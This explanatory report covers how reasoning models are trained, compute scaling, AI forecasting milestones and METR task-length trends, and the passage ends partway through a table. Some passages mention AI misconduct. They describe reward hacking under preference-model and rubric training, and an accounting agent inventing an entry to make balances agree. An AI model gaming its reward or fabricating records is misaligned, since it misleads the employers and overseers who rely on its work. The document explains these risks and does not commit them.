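# Reasoning models and the future of knowledge work: how fast AI is improving and when it could replace remote workers

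## What is a reasoning model, and what would it mean for one to replace a remote worker?

A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The first well-known examples, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, appeared between September 2024 and February 2025. They brought large gains in mathematics and programming, which raised the question of how much office work would be left for people if a machine could work through hard problems and also use a computer.

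### From predicting text to working through a problem

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit influences the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training feeds examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The model gains its knowledge this way, rather than from programmers writing it in by hand.

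In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Good predictions require more than grammar. For example, a model can better predict how a page of a bookkeeping manual continues if its weights capture something about bookkeeping. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't reliably make it answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions of the same sort.

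Developers then train the model further in a stage called post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For the first popular chatbots, the scores reflected which answers people preferred. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, cites an early result in which human raters liked a small model with this training about as much as a model over 100 times larger without it.

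To make a reasoning model, developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with tests, and reward it for getting them right. Suppose the model tries one problem sixteen times and reaches the right answer in four. Training then makes text like that in the four correct attempts more likely, and text like that in the other twelve less likely. Over many problems, this strengthens habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a figure or dropping a failed approach.

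Developers don't have to grade the individual reasoning steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, stressed in an early 2025 primer that DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for its final answer, and long chains of reasoning emerged anyway. Asking older models to work step by step already helped, but models like the original GPT-4 soon stopped benefiting from longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning made longer reasoning more useful.

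The method needs an easy way to tell good work from bad, which mathematics has and many jobs lack. Epoch AI gave the example of video editing, where the manual is online but the skill of judging each cut is not, and where feedback on a single editing decision is slow and expensive. It therefore expected AI that reliably does computer work to arrive well after AI that excels at mathematics.

### Training compute and inference compute

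Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training compute is used to make the model, and inference compute is used to run it. A reasoning model can use more inference compute on a hard question than on an easy one by writing more tokens before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute. Earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more pre-training.

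Situational Awareness gives a rough conversion from tokens to human thinking time. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes' thought, and a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so a working week's worth of written thought would cost $9.60. That figure is not equivalent to a wage, because the conversion measures the amount of text a model produces, not its quality, and because the customer also pays for the text the model reads, often the same material many times.

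### Three ways to reconcile the accounts

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the model writes a request, such as to open a file, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request. This loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or someone stops it.

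Reconciling a bank account shows the difference this makes. At the end of the month, a company's books put its bank balance at $50,000, but the bank's statement shows $51,150, and somebody has to find out why. The company has written a $1,200 cheque that the supplier hasn't cashed yet, and the bank has charged a $50 fee that nobody recorded. The cheque is already in the books, so the company only has to record the fee, which brings its books to the true balance of $49,950.

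A plain chatbot given both lists of transactions in the conversation starts writing its answer immediately. It can explain what a reconciliation is and may well spot the cheque. But if its first sentence gives the cheque as the only cause, it has done no earlier working that could have revealed the missing $50.

A reasoning model writes out that working before it answers. It pairs off the entries that match, lists what remains, finds that the cheque alone leaves a $50 gap, and goes back to look for the fee. Its answer is right, but the user still has to export the lists, paste them in, and post the correction.

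An agent can carry out the instruction itself. It opens the accounting system, downloads the statement, runs a short program to match the entries, posts the fee and files a report that lists the uncashed cheque. It can also do harm that a chatbot cannot, such as posting the fee twice or inventing an entry to make the balances agree.

*FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made of synthetic accounting documents, gives some idea of how much a tool can help. It ran each model's entries through a ledger program and sent the remaining differences back to the model. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three families of models. But the same feedback made smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at identifying what was inconsistent in the documents. A tool can therefore help a model reach the right total while making it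 worse at identifying what went wrong, which would be a serious problem in auditing.

On more realistic accounting tasks, agents do respectable work but seldom finish it reliably. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 tasks written by accountants, inside simulated companies with their own accounting systems, spreadsheets and files. The best model met 56.4% of the graders' criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% fully right at least once in eight. These were the models of July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The gap between partial credit and dependable completion still matters, because an employer needs the accounts completed.

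### Knowledge work and remote work

Knowledge work is work whose main product is information or judgement, such as accounts, contracts, software, designs or advice. Remote work, in the sense that matters for AI, is work a person can do entirely through a computer, wherever they sit. An accountant who goes into the office every day does remote work in this sense if they do all of it on a computer.

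Knowledge work and remote work overlap heavily but are not the same. Surgeons and judges are knowledge workers who have to work in person, and a sales manager may do nine tenths of the job by computer but win contracts by meeting clients for lunch. Forecasters tend to overlook the difference. Situational Awareness, for example, treats "cognitive jobs" and jobs that people could do remotely as one category. Remote work is the more useful category for a forecast because an AI without a body could in principle do all of it, though remote work covers only a minority of jobs.

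### Task, job, cost, adoption

People often confuse four claims about AI and work: that AI can do a task, that it can do a whole job, that it can do the work more cheaply than a person, and that employers have switched to AI. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Most published results concern tasks, and speeding up half of a person's tasks is far from doing that person's job. A widely cited study by OpenAI researchers and outside colleagues estimated that for over 46% of workers, GPT-4 and the software others would probably build around it could speed up most of their tasks. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats such studies as an upper bound on how much the technology available at the time could disrupt work.

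The tasks in a job depend on each other and on background knowledge. The accountant who reconciles the bank account also knows which supplier tends to bill twice, chases the missing invoice, and notices when an instruction is mistaken. Situational Awareness compares a model without this background to a smart new employee five minutes after arrival, who is not yet very useful. Errors also accumulate over a long piece of work. If a job has twenty steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all twenty without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real errors are not independent, and a good agent catches some of its own, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Even so, an AI can do well on single tasks and poorly on whole assignments.

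Cost also varies widely between models of similar ability. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. The comparison is not quite like for like. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Fable ran at its maximum reasoning setting while Astra ran at a different one, and that Fable's score excluded nine of the 122 tasks. Even so, a twentyfold difference in cost would decide many firms' choices between an AI and a salaried worker.

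The cost of using a model also includes checking and correcting its work. Suppose an accountant costs $40 an hour and needs an hour for the reconciliation, while an AI does it for $4. That is what GPT-6.2 Astra cost per task on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If the accountant then spends 45 minutes checking the result, the total comes to $34. If one reconciliation in five turns out wrong and the accountant has to redo it by hand, the average rises to $42, which is more than the accountant would have cost alone. Cheaper tokens could save at most $4 of that, while more reliable work would reduce both the checking and the repeats.

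Adoption depends on employers. Tawil rightly separates it from capability, because people who agree about what AI can do disagree about how quickly firms will reorganise around it. Licensing rules, the need for a person to verify high-stakes work and organisational inertia can all delay adoption even after AI is good enough and cheap enough.

The four claims need not come true in order, though. Tawil describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service kiosks and one employee to supervise them. Three people lose their jobs even though no kiosk does everything a cashier did. Similarly, a law firm could hire fewer junior lawyers long before any AI could do a junior lawyer's whole job.

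### The milestones that forecasters use

Forecasts of AI at work usually refer to one of a few named milestones. One is the drop-in remote worker, which Situational Awareness describes as an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and completes large projects over weeks on its own. It is "drop-in" because a firm could give it an existing job without the changes to procedures that a weaker AI requires. The milestone has no numerical test, so two observers could look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies.

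The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has defined its milestones more precisely. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Because this definition compares two losses, a company could meet it while its programmers were still contributing something.

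In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A SAR also needs what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run and learn the right lesson from them.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues write that it could therefore automate all white-collar work. Under the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a TED-AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI computing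 capacity.

TED-AI is therefore the closest to replacing remote workers, since its test counts remote jobs directly. AC and SAR concern two kinds of staff at a handful of AI companies, and they matter here mainly because AI that speeds up AI research could bring everything else forward. TED-AI could come too late or too early to mark the change in the job market. It sets the bar at the top expert, while most employers need somebody competent, so an ordinary drop-in remote worker could displace a great many people before TED-AI arrived. But TED-AI also describes only what AI is able to do, subject to a limit on computing power. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes, about a similar prediction, that even if AI could do most remote white-collar jobs, there might not be enough chips for it to do all of them at once. The TED-AI test also doesn't require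 the AI to cost less than a salary, or any employer to have used it.

As of December 2026, the leading public models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 65, 62 and 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, as Mynavi News reported in November. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely specified engineering tasks while directing hundreds of other agents. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as the human professional's in 41.3% of cases.

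## How do reasoning models get better?

A reasoning model gives better results if its developer does more reinforcement learning before release, or if its user has it reason for longer on each task. The developer pays for the training once, while the user pays for the longer reasoning every time, so the balance between the two affects what AI labour costs.

### One round of training

Most leading developers disclose little about how they train reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* names the Chinese company DeepSeek as the main exception. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model.

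DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. Simple programs scored the attempts for correctness. Attempts earned a second reward for putting the reasoning and the final answer in separately marked places. Each step then adjusted the model's weights slightly.

In symbols, let q be the question, θ the model's weights and o an answer. The model gives each possible answer a probability p(o | q, θ), and the scoring program gives it a reward r(o), say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training looks for the weights that make the average reward as high as possible:

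J(θ) = Σ p(o | q, θ) × r(o)

The sum runs over every possible answer, which nobody can list. A policy-gradient method therefore estimates from a sample of G attempts which way to move the weights:

change in θ ∝ (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ × ∇ log p(oᵢ | q, θ)

The last term is the direction that makes attempt i more likely. Aᵢ, the attempt's advantage, sets how far to move, and a negative advantage makes the attempt less likely. DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

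Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

In a simplified version of the bank reconciliation from the previous section, the model has found the uncashed cheque and has one choice left. It either looks for a bank fee, which leads to the right answer, or stops. Suppose it has a 25% chance of looking for the fee, and does so in one of four attempts. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

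If the choice depends on one adjustable number, the log-odds of looking for the fee, then with a step size of one, the four attempts raise that number by (1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.43. This raises the chance of looking for the fee from 25% to 34%. Real training steps are far smaller and change billions of weights at once.

If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) filter out questions on which every attempt gets the same score.

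DeepSeek's system generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, so the later updates relied on answers from a slightly outdated model. The full formula also discourages large changes to the model. It stops rewarding changes in an answer's probability beyond a set limit, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

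R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, mixed English with Chinese, and were poorly written. To make R1, DeepSeek added example conversations, a reward for keeping to one language, about 800,000 further examples of good answers, and a second stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage, separate models trained to predict human preferences scored answers to general questions. On ArenaHard, a test of how well answers please users, R1 scored 92.3 and R1-Zero scored 53.6, but R1's AIME score was only two points higher. DeepSeek used the preference scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing better work.

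### From exam questions to office work

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to check, and it had no reliable way to reward good writing. Much of what an office worker does requires these skills, and developers have since worked on all of them.

For work without a single right answer, developers now often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another model marks as met or unmet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores an answer by adding the weights of the good properties it has and the bad properties it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a letter to a client gives 3 points for explaining the missing $50, 2 for listing the uncashed cheque and 5 for not inventing an entry. A letter that explains the $50 but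 omits the cheque and invents nothing scores (3 + 5) / 10 = 0.8. A letter that covers both points but invents an entry scores 0.5, and so does a blank page, because it invents nothing. A model trained on a careless rubric can learn to exploit quirks like that one.

The marking can also go wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and found that the choice of judge still changed the trained model. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that judges often only read an answer, and so struggle to verify mechanical requirements even when the rubric lists them. Its remedy is to give the judge tools. For example, a judge with a program that counts words can check whether a report keeps to its word limit.

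*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training method that differs from R1's in several ways. For work that is hard to check, DeepSeek replaced the separate preference models with rubrics, and the model being trained also judges the answers and is trained to do so. DeepSeek also trained more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then merged them into a single student model. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist gives to each token. It therefore gets guidance on every token, whereas R1-Zero got one score for a whole answer.

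That single score is a bigger problem for agents. If an agent takes fifty actions to reconcile a set of accounts and posts one fee twice, a final score of zero penalizes the 49 correct actions as much as the mistake. *ToolVerse* (2026) therefore scores agents turn by turn. Agents also need somewhere to practise. A single DeepSeek cluster runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, each an isolated computing environment in which a model can run programs. DeepSeek also adapted its training system to sequences of a million tokens. That is about four working weeks of human thought by Situational Awareness's rough conversion, though files and tool results take up much of an agent's sequence.

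Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*. They trained an agent on simulated retail tasks that required it to use tools and follow company policies. In a preliminary run, its average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.44.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sets out one prominent view, that pre-training gives good solutions some probability and reinforcement learning turns rare successes into dependable ones. The evidence is that the model from before reinforcement learning often does as well as the trained one when both get many attempts.

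Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found support for this view and exceptions to it. They trained two mid-sized models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, the trained model solved more problems than the original in one attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. One exception was BoxNet, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved. Training raised the model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% in one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

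They also compared the strategies Qwen used before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have produced some of those strategies in a larger sample, so they weren't necessarily new.

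Training seems to help more on long tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents kept their lead over the original models as both were given more attempts, across several training algorithms and models. Part of the reason could be that reliability compounds over many steps. The twenty-step job in the previous section succeeds 36% of the time at 95% reliability per step, but only about once in 1,250 attempts at 70%. Training can therefore make a nearly hopeless job feasible by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do, which matters more to an employer than whether any single step is new.

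If reinforcement learning (RL) mostly amplifies abilities a model gained in pre-training, how much it helps should depend on pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues tested this with chess, where they could control both stages, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). The quality of a model's predictions after pre-training was a good indicator of its performance after RL, and models with more pre-training data improved faster per unit of RL compute. Spending on the two stages is therefore partly complementary.

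Gains in mathematics are a poor guide to gains elsewhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma models the same mathematics training, and on many tasks outside mathematics, one improved while the other got worse.

### Why equal gains need multiplied spending

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* plotted the model's AIME accuracy against training compute and against inference compute. Both charts used a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the compute, and on both the points rose in a roughly straight line. That means

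accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, b.

In late 2025, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord measured how accuracy rises with each kind of compute in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. The table applies Ord's rule of thumb to each kind of compute separately.

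| Accuracy | Inference compute needed | RL compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1× | 1× |
| 35% | 3× | 10× |
| 50% | 10× | 100× |
| 65% | 32× | 1,000× |
| 80% | 100× | 10,000× |

If a problem costs 10 cents in tokens at 20% accuracy, it costs $1 at 50% and $10 at 80%, so each 30-point gain multiplies the cost by ten.

The lines can't stay straight forever, since accuracy stops at 100%. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 hours of GPU time to fit an S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning:

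R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ the starting rate, A the ceiling, M the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B the steepness. If B is 1, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes nine times M, and reaching 99% takes 99 times M. Curves fitted to the first half of the largest run closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depended on the training method, and more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

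A straight line and an S-curve are hard to tell apart until the S-curve starts to flatten. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both to the same training runs, then trained for nearly twice as long. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off. In April 2026 Meta reported a straight-line trend for its Muse Spark model, but measured it on the problems used to train the model. Forecasts that extend such a line by several more factors of ten therefore go well beyond what these experiments tested.

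Developers could at first accept small gains per unit of reinforcement learning compute because they started with so little of it. Khatri and colleagues reported that R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have increased total training compute by about a third, and another tenfold increase would have more than tripled it. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord calculated that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from that point multiplies total training compute by 5.5. He expected perhaps another jump or two before the easy gains from reinforcement learning compute ran out.

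### Where the gains come from

To measure how much reasoning helped, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Epoch fitted a curve relating training compute to scores across OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute that corresponded to o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's actual compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute. Training o1 probably took less than 20% more compute than training GPT-4o.

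That is a large saving in training, but o1 also reasons for longer when it answers. To separate the two effects, Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch AI estimated that the combined gain was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. It attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to extended thinking.

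Epoch AI acknowledged a flaw in the split. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the apparent training gain came from longer answers. Ord used the same data to correct for this, drawing a line through Claude 3.7's scores at different token counts and extending it back to Claude 3.5's token count. The gap between that point and Claude 3.5's actual score is the gain from training for answers of equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from using up to about 30 times as many tokens.

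| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's correction is sound, and it makes his split better than Epoch AI's for working out who pays for the improvement. His split is less useful for working out what caused the improvement. Claude 3.5 could not have gained those 28 points on MATH just by writing more, since models without reasoning training soon stop benefiting from extra length. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning unlocked the longer reasoning. Most of the gain needed both the training and the longer reasoning, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

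The evidence is also narrow, because it comes from a single pair of models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Anthropic has not confirmed that it built one directly on the other. If Claude 3.7 had other improvements, the gain from reasoning training at equal length would be even smaller, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. The benchmarks also favour reasoning, because they mostly have short answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and little on tests of creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken.

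The price of AI labour depends on which reading is right. If the gain comes from training, AI labour is priced more like software. A developer that spends an extra $500 million on training and sells a billion tasks needs to recover 50 cents on each, and less as sales grow. If the gain comes from tokens, AI labour is priced more like human labour, because each task adds its own cost. Using thirty times as many tokens would raise the AI's cost for the reconciliation from $4 to $120, three times the accountant's $40. Employers would then use the best AI first for expensive work, such as legal advice or engineering, and leave cheaper work to weaker models or to people.

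Epoch AI has argued that reasoning models won't upset the balance between training compute and inference compute, though it called this view speculative. Developers have long been able to trade one for the other, for example by training a smaller model for longer so that it needs less compute to run. Past evidence suggests they do best when they use similar amounts of compute for each.

Ord's own charts also suggest that a given level of ability gets cheaper. They show o3 matching o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matching o3's scores with about a third of o3's tokens. Two such generations would cut the $120 reconciliation to about $13 at the same token price. Smaller models also lower costs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a rating of 3471 for its compact model on Codeforces, a programming contest, compared with 3348 for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro released earlier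 that year. The compact model also has adjustable reasoning effort, so a firm can pay for long reasoning on a difficult contract and very little on a routine invoice.

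## How fast has the length of tasks AI can finish been growing?

The length of software tasks that the best AI agents can finish in about half of attempts has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months since 2023. These figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to finish it, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right.

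### Timing people, then testing agents

AI progress is hard to chart over many years because models soon master each benchmark, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody has a test easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and hard enough for a 2025 model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) addresses this by measuring tasks by how long they take people. It combines 66 one-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, a larger set of software tasks called HCAST, and RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.

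METR times the tasks by hiring professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

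Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the time a person needs, the predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the same formula is a straight line in the logarithm of human time:

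log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the model's actual record of passes and failures most likely. It also divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

A model can consistently pass some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

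### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Setting p to 0.8 in the formula and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1, and a tenth if the slope is 0.6. The table uses the slope of 0.6 for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
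| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The slope is illustrative but realistic. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. The 20-second figure is less reliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. But the higher success rates matter most to employers, because finding and redoing failed work costs money.

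### From two seconds to a working day

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the earliest value, two seconds for GPT-2. The values for GPT-3.5, o1 and Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), by the journalist Timothy B. Lee. The value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the rest come from METR's January 2026 revision.

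| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
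| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

Going from 2 seconds to 12 hours takes about 14 doublings, or one every six months over the seven years from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI can finish was doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated how long a task each of 14 models could finish. The new estimates showed faster recent growth, but the overall doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old values for the three oldest models.

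| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Some of the change came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower early points and higher late ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in kind from the old ones. Even so, growth on both sets has been faster since 2023 than over the whole period.

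The scale may also exaggerate part of the rise. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. In METR's data, difficulty barely changed between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose again for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so the chart probably overstates progress in those years, though it doesn't overstate the climb from 40 minutes to 12 hours since then.

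The doubling time has held up well to other checks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but it wouldn't change the doubling time if it affected all tasks equally. If every human time is twice what it should be, for example, every horizon doubles, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. The trend would change only if the error differed between short and long tasks, perhaps because METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that.

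One explanation for the speed-up is the growth of reinforcement learning described in the previous section. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that the length of tasks AI can finish had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when METR's newest figures, described below, again implied a rate of about tenfold a year.

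### Running out of hard tasks

A test can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". With few failures on the longest tasks, the estimate depended more and more on details of the curve fitting.

One of those details, a penalty that grew with β², was a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat until METR removed it from its fitting program on March 3, 2026. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, beyond most of the tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The January values in the table above predate this correction.

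METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tested other choices, mostly on Opus 4.6, and found several that mattered more than the mistake:

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

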